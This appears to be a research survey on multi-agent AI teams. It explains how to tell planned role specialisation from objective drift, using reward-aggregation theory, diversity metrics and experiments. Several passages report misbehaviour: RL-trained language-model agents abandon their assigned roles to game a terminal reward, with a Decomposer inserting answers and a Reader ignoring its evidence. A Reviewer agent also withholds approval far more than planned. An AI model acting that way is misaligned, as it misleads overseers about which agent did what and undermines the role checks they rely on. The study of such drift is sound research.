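# Telling intended specialisation from unintended objective drift in teams of AI agents

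## What separates specialisation from drift?

A multi-agent system is a set of programs, called agents, that act in one environment. Agents that work towards a single outcome form a team, and team members often come to behave differently from one another. Some of this may be specialisation, which means stable differences in what the agents do. Some may be objective drift, a change after which an agent, or the whole team, pursues an outcome other than the one its designer wanted. The two can look alike from outside. An agent that stops doing half of its work may have left that half to another agent that does it better, or it may no longer be working for the team.

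Suppose three language models solve mathematics problems together. A planner breaks each problem into steps, a solver carries out the steps and writes an answer, and a reviewer approves the answer or sends it back. The designer wants correct answers that a person can follow step by step. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) experimented on a nearly identical team in *Beyond Division of Labor*, where the solver is called the Executor.

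### Agents, rewards and policies

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. An agent receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed and done so far to its next action, or to a probability for each available action. A reward is a number that measures how well things went.

Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard model of a team, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, which no agent necessarily sees in full. All the agents act at once, and each agent i chooses its action aᵢ based on its own history hᵢ. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on s and on the joint action a, which consists of all the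 agents' actions. Each agent receives its own new observation, but they all share a single reward R(s, a), which depends on the state and their joint action. Each agent has its own local policy, πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), and together these form the joint policy, π(a | h) = ∏ᵢ πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ). The best joint policy is the one with the highest expected reward over time.

Designers build such teams in two main ways. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn together in a shared environment. The designer chooses the reward, and training produces the policies. Any roles that appear are regularities in those policies, and nobody may have written them down or named them. The other way is to give a trained language model a role in a prompt. The policy is then the model together with its prompt and the conversation so far, and the agents may receive no reward while they work. One model can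 play every role. Yang and colleagues, for example, had a single model act as Planner, Executor and Reviewer, and repeated the experiment with other models. Designers can also combine the two approaches. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) trained prompted models further by reinforcement learning and found that accuracy could rise while the models left their assigned roles.

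### What a role contains

A role such as "reviewer" describes both a job and a set of rights and duties. Researchers on agent organisations separated the two long before anyone built teams from language models. *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002) defines a role as a set of constraints that an agent ought to follow once it accepts that role in a group. The paper's model, MOISE+, has three parts. The structural specification lists the roles, the groups, and the links between roles, which determine which agents may know about, talk to or command which others. The functional specification breaks a team goal into a tree of sub-goals and bundles these into missions. The deontic specification (the word means "concerning duty") connects the other two by stating which missions a role obliges an agent to take on and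 which it merely permits.

Their example is a football team. Midfield players are obliged to commit to one mission, which is to have the ball on the left of midfield and then pass it to the left attacker. The goalkeeper is permitted, but not obliged, to take on the mission that starts the whole attack. In the mathematics team, the functional part of the planner's role is to break the problem into steps. The deontic part is that it must hand over a plan and must not state a final answer. The reviewer's function is to check, but its role also gives it the power to hold an answer back, which no description of checking includes.

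OperA, set out in Dignum's (2004) doctoral thesis, *A Model for Organizational Interaction*, also covers what the agent agrees to. In *An Agent-Mediated Approach to the Support of Knowledge Sharing in Organizations*, Dignum, Dignum and Meyer (2004) explain that the designer of an agent society describes roles, objectives and norms in an organisational model. Agents that someone else may have built then take up those roles for their own purposes. A social contract, which the paper compares to a labour contract, records what each agent has committed itself to. The designer has only norms, rules and sanctions, and no control over the agents' internal workings, so the society's actual behaviour may differ from the intended behaviour and has to be checked against it.

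A role prompt is much weaker than these older models. Yang and colleagues call it their "degenerate case" because it contains functional and deontic clauses in prose but nothing enforces them. They call these clauses a role contract, which here means a written statement of what an agent in a given role must and must not do. The prohibitions matter most, because if the planner may also answer and the solver may also plan, both can do the same job and their roles are no longer separate.

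Role fidelity is how closely an agent's behaviour conforms to its assigned role, and role drift is a departure from that role, whether or not the team's score suffers. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, define role drift turn by turn, as a breach of the contract in a single message. Part of their measure counts the prohibited behaviours that the message shows and the required behaviours that it lacks. Their examples include a verifier that starts to plan and an executor that changes something no one approved. Such a message can be a breach even if it is factually correct, because the fault lies in which agent produced it.

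An agent can satisfy the deontic part of its role without satisfying the functional part. In one condition, Yang and colleagues made the Planner write in a message format that had no field for an answer, and it gave no final answers. But the Planner could still work out the problem, and a second model, acting as judge, found no functional division of labour in 7 to 19 per cent of the opening rounds it examined.

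### Three levels of goal

"The team's goal" can mean three things. The shared goal is the outcome the designer wants from the whole team, as the designer would judge it. For the mathematics team, this is correct answers that a person can follow. The specified objective is the reward function, prompt or metric the designer uses to express that goal to the agents. It is often narrower than the goal and may, for example, measure only the share of final answers that match an answer key. The third is what an agent actually pursues, which may match neither.

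An agent's goal can differ from what its designer wanted in two ways, and both can occur in the same system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls it goal misspecification when the objective does not capture what the designer wanted, and goal misgeneralisation when an AI learns a goal that appears correct during training but turns out to be wrong afterwards. Its example of misgeneralisation is a video-game agent that is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin, but learns to go to the end of the level instead. The reward was correct, but the agent could still learn the wrong goal because the two goals were nearly equivalent during training.

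*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goals in terms of behaviour, so that saying a program "pursues" a goal need not credit it with desires. An agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal, in a given setting, if it can be viewed as solving that task and it does so well without further tuning. The definition doesn't require the agent to represent the goal internally. It also allows several goals to fit the same behaviour, which causes most of the difficulty in telling specialisation from drift. Behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent still has the abilities the intended goal requires. One agent in the paper got stuck near the edge of its map when its visual input was turned upside down, and the paper classes this as a breakdown because the agent's behaviour no longer served any goal.

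Different behaviour does not imply different objectives. In Amato's model, every agent has the same reward function R(s, a), but the definition of the best joint policy does not require the local policies to be similar. A planner and a reviewer that both aim for correct answers will write quite different messages. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) points out that agents with equal capabilities can learn distinct policies that benefit the team, and that even agents running identical networks can behave differently if their observations are rich enough.

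Similar behaviour does not show a shared objective either, and assuming that it does is more dangerous. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, accompanied in training by an expert bot that visited them correctly. The agent learned to follow the bot and did very well. An observer would have said that the two had the same aim. When the researchers swapped in an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following despite repeated penalties that it could observe. In another experiment, agents gathered apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained only on short episodes, with monsters nearly always present, collected shields just as a well-trained agent would. When the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields, even though this meant gathering fewer apples.

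### The four cases

We can classify any difference between agents by whether the designer planned it and whether it serves the shared goal. These questions are independent, so there are four cases.

| | It serves the shared goal | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The designer planned it** | Planned division of labour | Design error |
| **Nobody planned it** | Useful emergent role | Drift |

Having the planner write the steps and leave the answer to the solver is a planned division of labour, at least where the plan makes the work easier to follow. A useful role can also emerge without a prompt. For example, the solver might start listing its assumptions before it calculates, which helps the reviewer catch more mistakes.

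People tend to forget design error because the agents are doing what the designer told them to do. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the Reviewer had to approve an answer before it went to an outside evaluator, which knew the solution and gave hints after a failure. The Reviewer often refused. In a single exploratory run with one model, the researchers left every role prompt as it was but submitted an answer in each round regardless, and the share of initially failed problems that the team went on to solve rose from 0.198 to 0.613. Yang and colleagues call the approval requirement a trade-off rather than a defect, since a strict reviewer saves evaluations, which may be expensive. Whether it was an error therefore depends on how much the designer cares about saving evaluations, which is a question about the shared goal. The design also doesn't fully explain the refusals, because the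 designers gave the Reviewer the power to refuse but did not plan how often it would do so. The only clause that forbade approval, which applied straight after a failure, covered just 19 per cent of its refusals.

As an example of drift, suppose a reviewer is trained alongside a strong solver, so that "approve what is correct" and "approve what this solver writes" nearly always give the same verdict. The designer then installs a cheaper solver, and the reviewer approves its mistakes. The reviewer hasn't changed internally since training, but the change of solver is enough to make it act from then on for something other than the shared goal. A reviewer that produced gibberish would be just as unplanned and useless, but that would be breakdown rather than drift, and it would need a different repair.

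Role drift does not correspond to any one of the four cases. In MOISE+, Hübner and colleagues describe a set P of behaviours that achieve the team's purpose and a set S of behaviours that the role structure allows. The designer tries to bring S close to P, but the overlap is seldom perfect. A team may follow every rule and still fail, which puts it inside S but outside P. An agent may also step outside S and remain in P. For example, a planner may notice that the solver has misread the question and supply the right answer itself, in breach of its contract. This is role drift without objective drift, unless the designer values the separation of roles itself, perhaps because an auditor relies on it, in which case the same act counts against the shared goal.

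### Why the team's score cannot sort them

Whether a difference was planned depends on what the designer wrote in the prompts, built into the architecture or put into the reward. Two teams with different histories can have the same outcomes, so no outcome measure, including the score, can show whether a difference was planned. The score can help show whether the difference serves the shared goal, but only as far as the specified objective agrees with that goal. If the metric counts correct answers and the designer also wanted answers a person could follow, the score need not fall when the team's answers become impossible to follow.

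Yang and colleagues compared their role-prompted team with one in which all three agents received the same generic prompt. With one of the models, gemma-4, the two teams worked differently but did equally well on their first answers. All three agents stated their own final answer in the opening round in 97 per cent of cases without roles and in none with them, though part of this difference reflects the generic prompt, which asks every agent for an answer. The agents with roles divided the labour, while those without each solved the problem in turn. The difference in how often the team's first submitted answer was correct was 0.0000, with an interval of about one and a half percentage points either side. After failed first answers had gone back for revision, the team with roles scored 0.846 and the team without scored 0.921. Much of that gap appears to come from the Reviewer's gate, although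 a reader who saw only the two scores might suspect that an agent in the role-prompted team had drifted.

Knowing that the task favours specialists also doesn't tell us whether the differences in a particular team increase its reward. Amir and colleagues define the heterogeneity gain as the best reward a team can get when its agents may differ minus the best it can get when all must behave alike. This gain is a property of the task, so it can be positive even if a particular team's agents differ in unhelpful ways. The underlying problem is underspecification, in which many different trained systems satisfy the specified objective equally well. Shah and colleagues note that the system training produces can depend on chance, including the random numbers from which a network starts. A designer who trains the mathematics team twice could get one reviewer that checks the work and another that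 trusts the solver, with the same score for both until the solver changes.

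## When does a shared goal reward specialists?

A team benefits from specialists only if its reward combines the agents' work in a way that favours specialisation. Amir and colleagues worked out which ways of combining the work do this when agents of equal ability divide limited effort among several tasks. Their theorems concern the best reward a team could earn. To study what agents learn in practice, researchers train teams and measure how far their members come to differ.

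### How a reward combines the agents' effort

Let N agents work on M tasks. Agent i puts effort rᵢⱼ ≥ 0 into task j, and each agent's efforts add up to at most 1. These efforts form a matrix A, with one row per agent and one column per task. Effort can be any contribution, such as troops sent to a battlefield or a robot's closeness to a goal.

The reward comes from this matrix in two steps. For each task j, an inner operator Tⱼ turns the column aⱼ, which holds every agent's effort on that task, into a score. An outer operator U then merges the M scores into a single team reward:

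R(A) = U(T₁(a₁), …, T_M(a_M))

Both operators are symmetric, so it does not matter which agent supplied an effort or which task earned a score. Raising an input never lowers either operator's output.

Common choices for the inner operator are max, mean and min. With max, the most committed agent sets a task's score, which suits a search where one finder is enough. With mean, all agents' contributions count equally. With min, the least committed agent sets the score, as when all the agents have to reach the same place. An outer min makes the reward depend on the worst-served task, so the team has to attend to every task.

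A team is homogeneous if every agent has the same row in the matrix. R_hom is the best reward such a team can get, and R_het is the best reward without that restriction. The heterogeneity gain is ΔR = R_het − R_hom. It is never negative, because the teams considered for R_het include the homogeneous ones.

### The same specialists under three rewards

Two teams each have two agents and two tasks, with min as the outer operator. In the first team, both agents split their effort evenly between the tasks, while in the second, each agent puts all its effort into a different task.

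| Inner operator | Reward when both agents split 0.5/0.5 | Reward when each agent takes one task | Heterogeneity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| min | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With the even split, every column contains two efforts of 0.5, so all three inner operators return 0.5. With the specialists, every column contains a 1 and a 0. Max then gives each task a score of 1, mean gives 0.5, and min gives 0 because one agent contributes nothing to the task.

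The specialists do the same thing in all three rows, but their division of labour doubles the reward in one case, leaves it unchanged in another and eliminates it in the last. Even with a detailed description of their behaviour, we could not tell which case we were in without also knowing the reward.

The middle row matters most for judging drift. Under mean, one agent could split its effort 0.7/0.3 and the other 0.3/0.7, and the team would still earn 0.5. The same holds for any pair whose efforts on each task add up to 1, so chance may determine which arrangement training produces. A difference that leaves the reward unchanged is therefore not evidence of drift. But the agents' differences must offset each other for the reward to stay the same. If one agent splits 0.7/0.3 while the other stays at 0.5/0.5, the mean effort on the second task falls to 0.4, and so does the reward.

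Amir and colleagues illustrate this neutrality with the well-known Colonel Blotto game, in which a team of colonels distributes troops over several battlefields against a fixed opponent. The side with more troops on a battlefield wins it, so only the team's total there matters. The result is the same whether one colonel sends the whole force or two send half each. If troops under different colonels fought less well together, the team would do better by concentrating each colonel's troops.

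The heterogeneity gain is zero in both the neutral and harmful rows, so we can't use a gain of zero to tell whether a particular team's specialists are harming the team.

### Why the shape of the operators decides

The three rows differ in how their inner operators respond to inequality. If two lists of numbers have the same total, one majorises the other when its largest entry is at least as large, its two largest entries together are at least as large, and so on. The list (1, 0) majorises (0.7, 0.3), which in turn majorises (0.5, 0.5). A symmetric function is Schur-convex if a list that is more unequal in this sense never gives a lower value, and Schur-concave if it never gives a higher one. Max is Schur-convex and min is Schur-concave. Mean is both, since it depends only on the total. Either property is strict if more inequality always changes the value, unless the two lists hold the same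 numbers in a different order.

In their Theorem 3.1, Amir and colleagues assume at least two agents and two tasks, inner operators that are all strictly Schur-convex, and an outer operator that rises whenever any single score rises. The heterogeneity gain is then positive, with one exception. This is because the effort in the best homogeneous allocation can be redistributed, without changing the total on each task, so that as many agents as possible spend all their effort on a single task and a few cover the remaining fractions. This makes the columns more unequal, which raises the scores and therefore the reward.

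The exception is a task structure where the best homogeneous teams put all their effort into a single task, which leaves nothing to redistribute. Suppose a task's score is the sum of the squares of the agents' efforts on it, and the reward is the sum of the scores. The inner operator is strictly Schur-convex because squaring favours concentrated effort. Two agents that both put everything into the first task earn 2, and no allocation earns more. Each agent should therefore concentrate on one task, but the team gains nothing if the agents choose different tasks.

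Theorem 3.2 covers the opposite case, in which every inner operator is Schur-concave, and shows that the gain is then zero whatever the outer operator. If each specialist's effort on a task is replaced with the team's average effort on that task, the total effort on each task stays the same but is spread evenly across the agents, so no task's score falls. The new team is homogeneous, and its reward is at least as high as the specialists' reward.

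Theorem 3.3 concerns the outer operator and needs more assumptions. Task scores must never be negative, a task that nobody works on must score zero, and the scores must add up to the same total however the agents divide their effort. Under these assumptions, the gain is again zero if the outer operator is strictly Schur-convex. Such an operator's output is largest when one task has the entire score, and a homogeneous team can achieve that by working on one task together. The fixed total is a demanding condition that holds when the inner operator is mean but fails with max, since the specialists' scores in the example add up to 2 and the even split's scores add up to 1.

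Specialists tend to help when the inner operator rewards concentration and the outer operator rewards balance. The theorems do not fully cover the extreme cases, min and max. For instance, Theorem 3.1 does not apply to the example, because an outer min does not rise when the better-served task improves. Amir and colleagues therefore calculated all nine combinations of min, mean and max directly. When agents can divide their effort freely, the gain is positive only for an inner max with either an outer min or an outer mean. In both cases the gain is (M − 1)/M, which gives the 0.5 in the table for two tasks.

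The gain also depends on whether agents can divide their effort. If every agent must choose exactly one task, the averaging argument behind Theorem 3.2 fails, because an agent cannot put half its effort into each of two tasks. All the agents in a homogeneous team then choose the same task, and the others get no effort. Under an outer min and an inner mean, specialists gain nothing when effort is divisible, but they gain ⌊N/M⌋/N when it is not, where the brackets mean rounding down. Two agents with two tasks therefore gain 0.5 when effort is indivisible.

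In the mathematics team, the shared goal rewards specialists if an answer is only as good as the weakest of planning, solving and reviewing, and one capable agent is enough for each stage. If instead the agents' contributions to a stage add up, a planner that does some solving and a solver that does some planning can do as well as two strict specialists. The assumption that agents are symmetric limits this kind of analysis, since agents with different abilities often have an obvious reason to specialise.

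### What happens when the agents have to learn

Amir and colleagues tested the theory by training two kinds of team under each reward, one with a separate neural network for each agent and one with a single network shared by all agents. The measured gain is the first team's return minus the second's. The simplest test was a game with one step and no observations, in which four agents chose how much effort to give each of four tasks. The measured values are averages over nine random seeds.

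| Outer, inner operator | Divisible effort: predicted | Divisible effort: measured | One task per agent: predicted | One task per agent: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min, max | 0.75 | 0.690 | 1 | 1.0 |
| mean, max | 0.75 | 0.722 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| min, mean | 0 | 0.000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| max, max | 0 | 0.029 | 0 | 0.0 |
| max, min | 0 | −0.037 | 0 | 0.0 |

The match is exact when each agent picks one task and close when effort is divisible. The small negative value shows how the measured gain can differ from the theoretical one. With eight agents and eight tasks, a reward with an outer max and an inner min gave a measured gain of −0.75 (standard deviation 0.5). Agents earn that reward only when all eight pick the same task, and separate networks took longer to agree on one. The measured gain therefore reflects both the value of specialists and the difficulty of training them.

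The next experiments used simulated worlds in which agents have to move. In a capture task, agents steered towards goals and were rewarded at each step according to how close they were. An outer min with an inner max, which rewards the agents for covering every goal, produced a gain of 0.21. The shared network sent both agents to the midpoint between two goals, while the separate networks sent them to different goals.

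Amir and colleagues note, however, that the specialists took indirect routes that exaggerated the difference between their paths, and attribute this to the reward. The formula for effort compares an agent's distances to the goals, so moving away from the other agent's goal also counts as effort. If the designer only wanted both goals covered, the detour serves the specified objective but not the shared goal.

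In a game of tag, two learning agents chased two escapees that followed fixed rules. Effort was all or nothing, since an agent had either caught an escapee or not. The theory predicted a gain for three combinations. The gain was 3.47 for an outer min with an inner max, 1.68 for an outer min with an inner mean, and 0.36 for an outer mean with an inner max. The last result had a standard deviation of 1.44 over nine seeds, so it hardly confirms the prediction. In football, only part of the reward had the two-step form, and the team received the rest for moving the ball towards the goal and keeping the opponent off it. The two combinations with a predicted gain produced gains of 1.76 and 1.18, while the gains for the two controls stayed near zero.

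The researchers returned to the capture task and gave agents with a shared network a sensor that detected nearby teammates. The farther the sensor reached, the less separate networks helped, because agents that could sense each other could head for different goals while running the same network. A small measured gain from separate networks can therefore mean either that the task does not reward specialists or that the agents with the shared network have already specialised.

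Amir and colleagues also automated the search for rewards that favour specialists, using a method called Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS). It runs both kinds of team in an environment with adjustable parameters and measures the gain. The simulator is differentiable, so it can calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the gain. HetGPS then adjusts the parameters to increase the gain while both teams continue learning. In the capture task, the parameters controlled the shape of the two operators, from min-like through mean to max-like. Starting from mean for both, HetGPS moved the inner operator towards max and the outer one towards min across 13 seeds. It did the same in three runs that began with the opposite shapes.

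This supports the theory, although the search could choose only among operators that the theory had suggested. HetGPS is also not guaranteed to converge. It can be run in reverse to look for rewards under which identical agents do just as well as differing ones. A tester could use those environments to produce differences between agents that are already known to be unnecessary.

### How roles emerge in training

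MARL teams often share one network because a policy learns faster when it trains on every agent's experience, but agents with the same observations then behave alike. Separate networks allow more variety, but each agent must learn everything for itself. *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) is designed so that agents share what they learn to the extent that their roles are similar.

A network called the role encoder takes an agent's current observation and produces a probability distribution over points in a three-dimensional space. A point drawn from that distribution is the agent's role, which researchers call a latent role embedding because nobody gives the coordinates a meaning in advance. A second network, the role decoder, turns the point into the parameters of the agent's own policy, and similar points produce similar policies.

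Nothing yet makes these points behave like roles, so Wang and colleagues added two terms to the training loss. The first ties an agent's role to its behaviour over time by making the role and the agent's history as informative about each other as possible. Without it, roles could change with every new observation. The second pushes each pair of agents to have either similar roles or clearly different behaviour. It uses a learned measure of how dissimilar two agents' histories are, and keeps most dissimilarities low so that the team does not split into more roles than it needs.

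The tests were small battles in the video game StarCraft II. When ten marines faced eleven, the learned roles first grouped the marines by position, which helped them form an arc around the enemy. Later the roles depended on remaining health, so the healthiest marines moved forward to draw fire and the injured ones fell back. On another map, the team sent two units forward, one at a time, to set off the enemy's exploding units. Both died while the rest stayed out of range. Someone who watched only one of those two units would see it leave its team and get killed, even though it was doing what the team needed.

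Specialisation and success grew together on a map with one medical unit, two heavy infantry units and seven marines. The roles were random at first. By six million training steps, the medical unit had its own role and the team had begun to win. It won more as the roles of the two kinds of infantry diverged. Without the two added terms, the system never won on this map. This is good evidence that pressure towards roles helped overall, but some of the differences it produced may have contributed nothing.

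Wang and colleagues suggest that a threshold on the learned dissimilarity could help decide when a behaviour counts as a role. On the same map, the dissimilarity averaged 0.96 between units of different types and 0.08 between units of the same type. But these types have different abilities (only the medical unit can heal), so a threshold that separates medical units from marines may not separate two marines with different jobs.

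*RODE* (2020), the successor to ROMA, groups the available actions by their effects, and each group becomes the set of actions open to one role. A role selector gives every agent a role for a fixed number of steps, during which the agent can take only that role's actions. This resembles a role contract whose prohibitions the agent cannot break. The selector can still choose the wrong role, however, and an agent can still perform poorly in a suitable one.

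### Measuring how much agents differ

ROMA's dissimilarity is something each system learns for itself, which makes it hard to compare across teams. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, proposed a measure with a fixed definition. It compares two agents by asking what each would do if it received the same observation, and averages the answer over a set O of observations collected while the team runs:

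d(i, j) = (1/|O|) Σₒ W₂(πᵢ(o), πⱼ(o))

Here W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least movement needed to turn one probability distribution into another, counting both how much probability moves and how far. If each agent always chooses one fixed action, W₂ is the distance between the two agents' actions. System Neural Diversity (SND) is the average of d(i, j) over all pairs of agents. If every pair is equally far apart, SND does not depend on team size, so researchers can compare large teams with small ones. SND falls when more agents adopt the same behaviour.

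SND takes only the agents' policies as input, not the reward, so it measures how much the agents differ but not what the difference is for. In the example with two tasks, we can treat each agent's split of effort as its action. The specialists then choose (1, 0) and (0, 1), which lie √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Their SND is 1.41 whether the specialisation doubles the reward, leaves it unchanged or reduces it to zero.

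A single number also does not show which agents differ. Suppose four agents in a team of five behave identically and the fifth is at distance 1 from each of them. Four of the ten pairs are then at distance 1 and the rest at 0, so SND is 0.4. A team in which every pair is at distance 0.4 has the same score, though no agent differs more than the others. Bettini and colleagues acknowledge that reducing a whole system to one value loses a lot of information. The table of pairwise distances keeps more of it, but covers only the observations in the set O, so two agents that would behave differently in a situation the team never met can still look identical.

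### What a bonus for diversity does

Many methods try to produce specialists by directly encouraging agents to behave differently from one another. Some give an agent a bonus when its behaviour reveals which agent it is, and others, like ROMA, add a term to the training loss. *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) argues that this changes the learning objective, so the policy that training favours may no longer be the best one for the original task.

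In the two-task example, we could add a bonus that is zero for identical agents, β for full specialists, and proportional to the agents' difference in intermediate cases. When the inner operator is mean, the even split and full specialisation earn the same original reward, so even a tiny bonus leads the team to specialise. This does no harm, but we can attribute the resulting difference only to the bonus. When the inner operator is min, identical agents earn 0.5 and full specialists earn 0 + β. Once β exceeds 0.5, full specialisation is the best policy under the new objective, and the original reward would fall to zero because of a design error rather than drift.

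Whether a bonus causes trouble depends on its weight. Wang and colleagues chose the weights of ROMA's two terms by trying several values, then used the same weights in every experiment. The good results show that these weights were tolerable on those maps, but they may not be on a new task with a different reward scale.

### Setting diversity without changing the reward

Diversity Control (DiCo), the alternative that Bettini and colleagues propose, builds the amount of difference into the policies. Each agent's policy is the sum of a part that all the agents share, π_h, and an individual part, π_{h,i}, which DiCo rescales:

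πᵢ(o) = π_h(o) + (SND_des / SND_now) · π_{h,i}(o)

SND_des is the diversity the designer wants, and SND_now is the diversity of the individual parts before rescaling. For agents that choose fixed actions, the shared part cancels out when we compare two agents, and multiplying the individual parts by a number multiplies every distance between them by the same number. Multiplying the individual parts by SND_des / SND_now therefore gives exactly the desired diversity. A target of zero leaves only the shared policy.

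DiCo leaves the reward unchanged but restricts which policies the agents can learn. Any diversity target above zero rules out a fully uniform team. In one experiment, both agents had to reach the same goal, so diversity was a handicap, but the target forced them to find different ways of getting there. Such differences come from the design, even though no reward encouraged them.

When the two agents had separate goals, their reward rose with the diversity target. Agents with a target differed mostly in the area between the goals, where they needed to move in opposite directions, and behaved alike where both goals were in the same direction. Agents trained without a target sometimes differed where it served no purpose, so the same pair had both useful and useless differences, which a single diversity score would have added together.

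Training can also fail to produce specialisation that would increase reward. In a version of tag with two chasers and one evader, chasers trained without a diversity target reached a diversity of about 0.3, and both ran after the evader. When the researchers set a target of 0.6, the chasers learned to cut off escape routes and trap the evader between them, and their reward almost doubled, although the reward function had not changed. A team of near-identical agents is therefore weak evidence that specialists would not help with its task.

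### How much difference helped, and when

*The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) used SND and DiCo to study larger tasks, mainly simulated football against opponents with a hand-written strategy. In two-against-two matches without kicking, a diversity of 0.2 worked better than 0.1 or 0.5. With kicking, which gives agents more possible actions, the best setting was 0.75. There is therefore no universal healthy level of diversity to check a team against.

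In five-against-five soccer without kicking, teams with controlled diversity averaged a score of about 1, meaning they scored in nearly every match, while homogeneous teams averaged 0.75. With kicking, teams with no limit on their diversity became extremely diverse and failed to learn the game. Bettini and colleagues explain that these agents did not share the skills every player needs, such as handling the ball. The soccer results rest on three training seeds each, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

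The researchers also played their best diverse team against their best homogeneous team 10,000 times, and the diverse team won 50.6 per cent of the matches. Some of the remaining matches may have been draws, because a match could end without a goal. So many matches make the comparison between these two trained teams precise, but it still covers only one team of each kind.

One player in the diverse teams became a goalkeeper, although all the players were physically identical and nobody had assigned the role. It stayed in its own goal area and blocked attacks. The pairwise distances showed that it behaved very differently from its four teammates, but they could not have shown that it was a goalkeeper, since a player stuck in its own goal might stand out just as clearly. The researchers recognised the role by watching the player make saves.

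In the same study, a difference between agents that was useless at first later proved valuable. Two agents of different sizes, joined together, had to pass through two gaps to reach their goal. At first both gaps were wide, and all the teams learned the task with little or no diversity. At training iteration 100 the researchers narrowed one gap so that the larger agent no longer fitted, and every team's success rate fell to about half. Agents with separate networks then grew more diverse and learned to send the larger agent through the larger gap, which homogeneous teams never learned to do.

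At iteration 700 the researchers widened the gap again. Both kinds of team returned to full performance, but the heterogeneous team stayed highly diverse. For the next 200 iterations the differences between its agents brought no benefit, and an observer might have taken them for a leftover or a sign that something had gone wrong. When the researchers narrowed the gap again at iteration 900, the heterogeneous team's performance did not drop, while the homogeneous team returned to its earlier failure rate.

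## Can a team's score rise while its members abandon their roles?

A team trained only on its final answers can raise its score without every agent getting better at its assigned job. Cao and colleagues tested this with two small teams of language models. Both teams answered more questions correctly after training, but in each team one member had moved away from the job in its prompt.

### Two teams and one reward

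The first team answers yes-or-no questions using Wikipedia. One model turns the question into a search query, and a search program finds passages by matching terms. The search program stays fixed during training. A second model, the Reader, gives the answer. Its instructions are to use the passages, say so if they don't support an answer, and not rely on outside knowledge that conflicts with them. Both models have 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

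The second team answers questions that take several steps, such as "What is the population of the country where Mount Everest is located?" A Decomposer with 7 billion parameters receives the question and some supporting passages, and writes two to four simpler sub-questions. A Solver with 0.5 billion parameters answers them in order. The Decomposer's prompt instructs it to refer to earlier answers by number, so the second sub-question should ask for the population of "#1". It must not write "Nepal", because identifying the country is the Solver's job.

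Cao and colleagues trained both teams by reinforcement learning with a single terminal reward, R(y), which depends only on the final answer y. Two teams that give the same answers therefore receive the same reward, whichever agent did the work. A perfect answer checker would not change this, since it too would assess only y.

But a reward that doesn't depend on who did the work isn't enough to move work from one agent to another. Work moves only if a shortcut earns more reward than the assigned role. The Reader's shortcut is to answer from memory (facts the model learned before this training), which avoids errors from the misleading passages that the search program sometimes returns. The Decomposer's shortcut is to write the answer into the sub-question, because the Solver often can't answer an abstract sub-question but can copy an answer it contains.

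Cao and colleagues deliberately chose a weak Solver. In practice, a large model often plans while a smaller one carries out the steps, but the gap in ability also increases the pressure to cheat. The second experiment is therefore good evidence that this kind of drift can happen, but not of how common it is.

The Reader's shortcut need not reflect a general tendency of reinforcement learning to favour memory. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained tiny language models in a puzzle world where a familiar tool usually works but sometimes stops working for good. After one failure, when retrying the familiar tool was still the better choice, reinforcement learning cut the models' probability of switching tools from 22 to 10 per cent. After two failures, when switching was the better choice, it raised that probability from 56 to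 77 per cent. Training moved the models towards whichever tool was more likely to work, so a Reader with a more reliable search program might learn to rely more on its passages. This extrapolates from models hundreds of times smaller than the Reader.

### What the probes measured

Cao and colleagues used role-fidelity probes to measure what the team's score could not. Each probe tests for a behaviour that a role requires or forbids. The Reader's probe replaces the passage with one that implies the opposite answer. For example, one question asks whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. The original passages place both in California, so the answer is yes. The altered version moves Mount Diablo to Nevada, so a Reader that uses the passages should answer no. Evidence-following accuracy is the share of questions on which the Reader gives the answer that the altered passage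 supports.

For the Decomposer, the researchers measured the insertion rate, the share of sub-questions that contain an answer the Solver was supposed to find. In one example, the Decomposer wrote "Pecos County, Texas" where it should have written "#1". The answer to the whole question was a different county, so the Solver still had a step left. A high insertion rate shows the Decomposer is taking over some of the Solver's work, but not necessarily all of it.

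According to the paper's text and training curves, the Reader's evidence-following accuracy fell gradually from 0.86 to 0.54, close to the 0.506 that a Reader would score if it ignored the passages. The Decomposer's insertion rate rose from 0.14 to 0.60, tripling in a single pass through the training data after the fourth pass. In all three training runs, the insertion rate ended two to five times as high as it began.

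The paper gives more than one value for the Reader after training on the terminal reward alone:

| Where the value appears | Evidence-following accuracy | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Text and training curves | 0.54 | rises, with no figure in the text |
| Table of final results | 0.589 | 0.447 |
| Comparison of penalty strengths | 0.75 | 0.34 |

All three values are below the starting point of 0.86, so there was clearly a fall, but its size could be anything from 0.11 to 0.32.

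Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had fine-tuned the Reader on examples. The original model, given the same role prompt, had an evidence-following accuracy of only 0.659, so the training on final answers may have partly undone what the fine-tuning had added.

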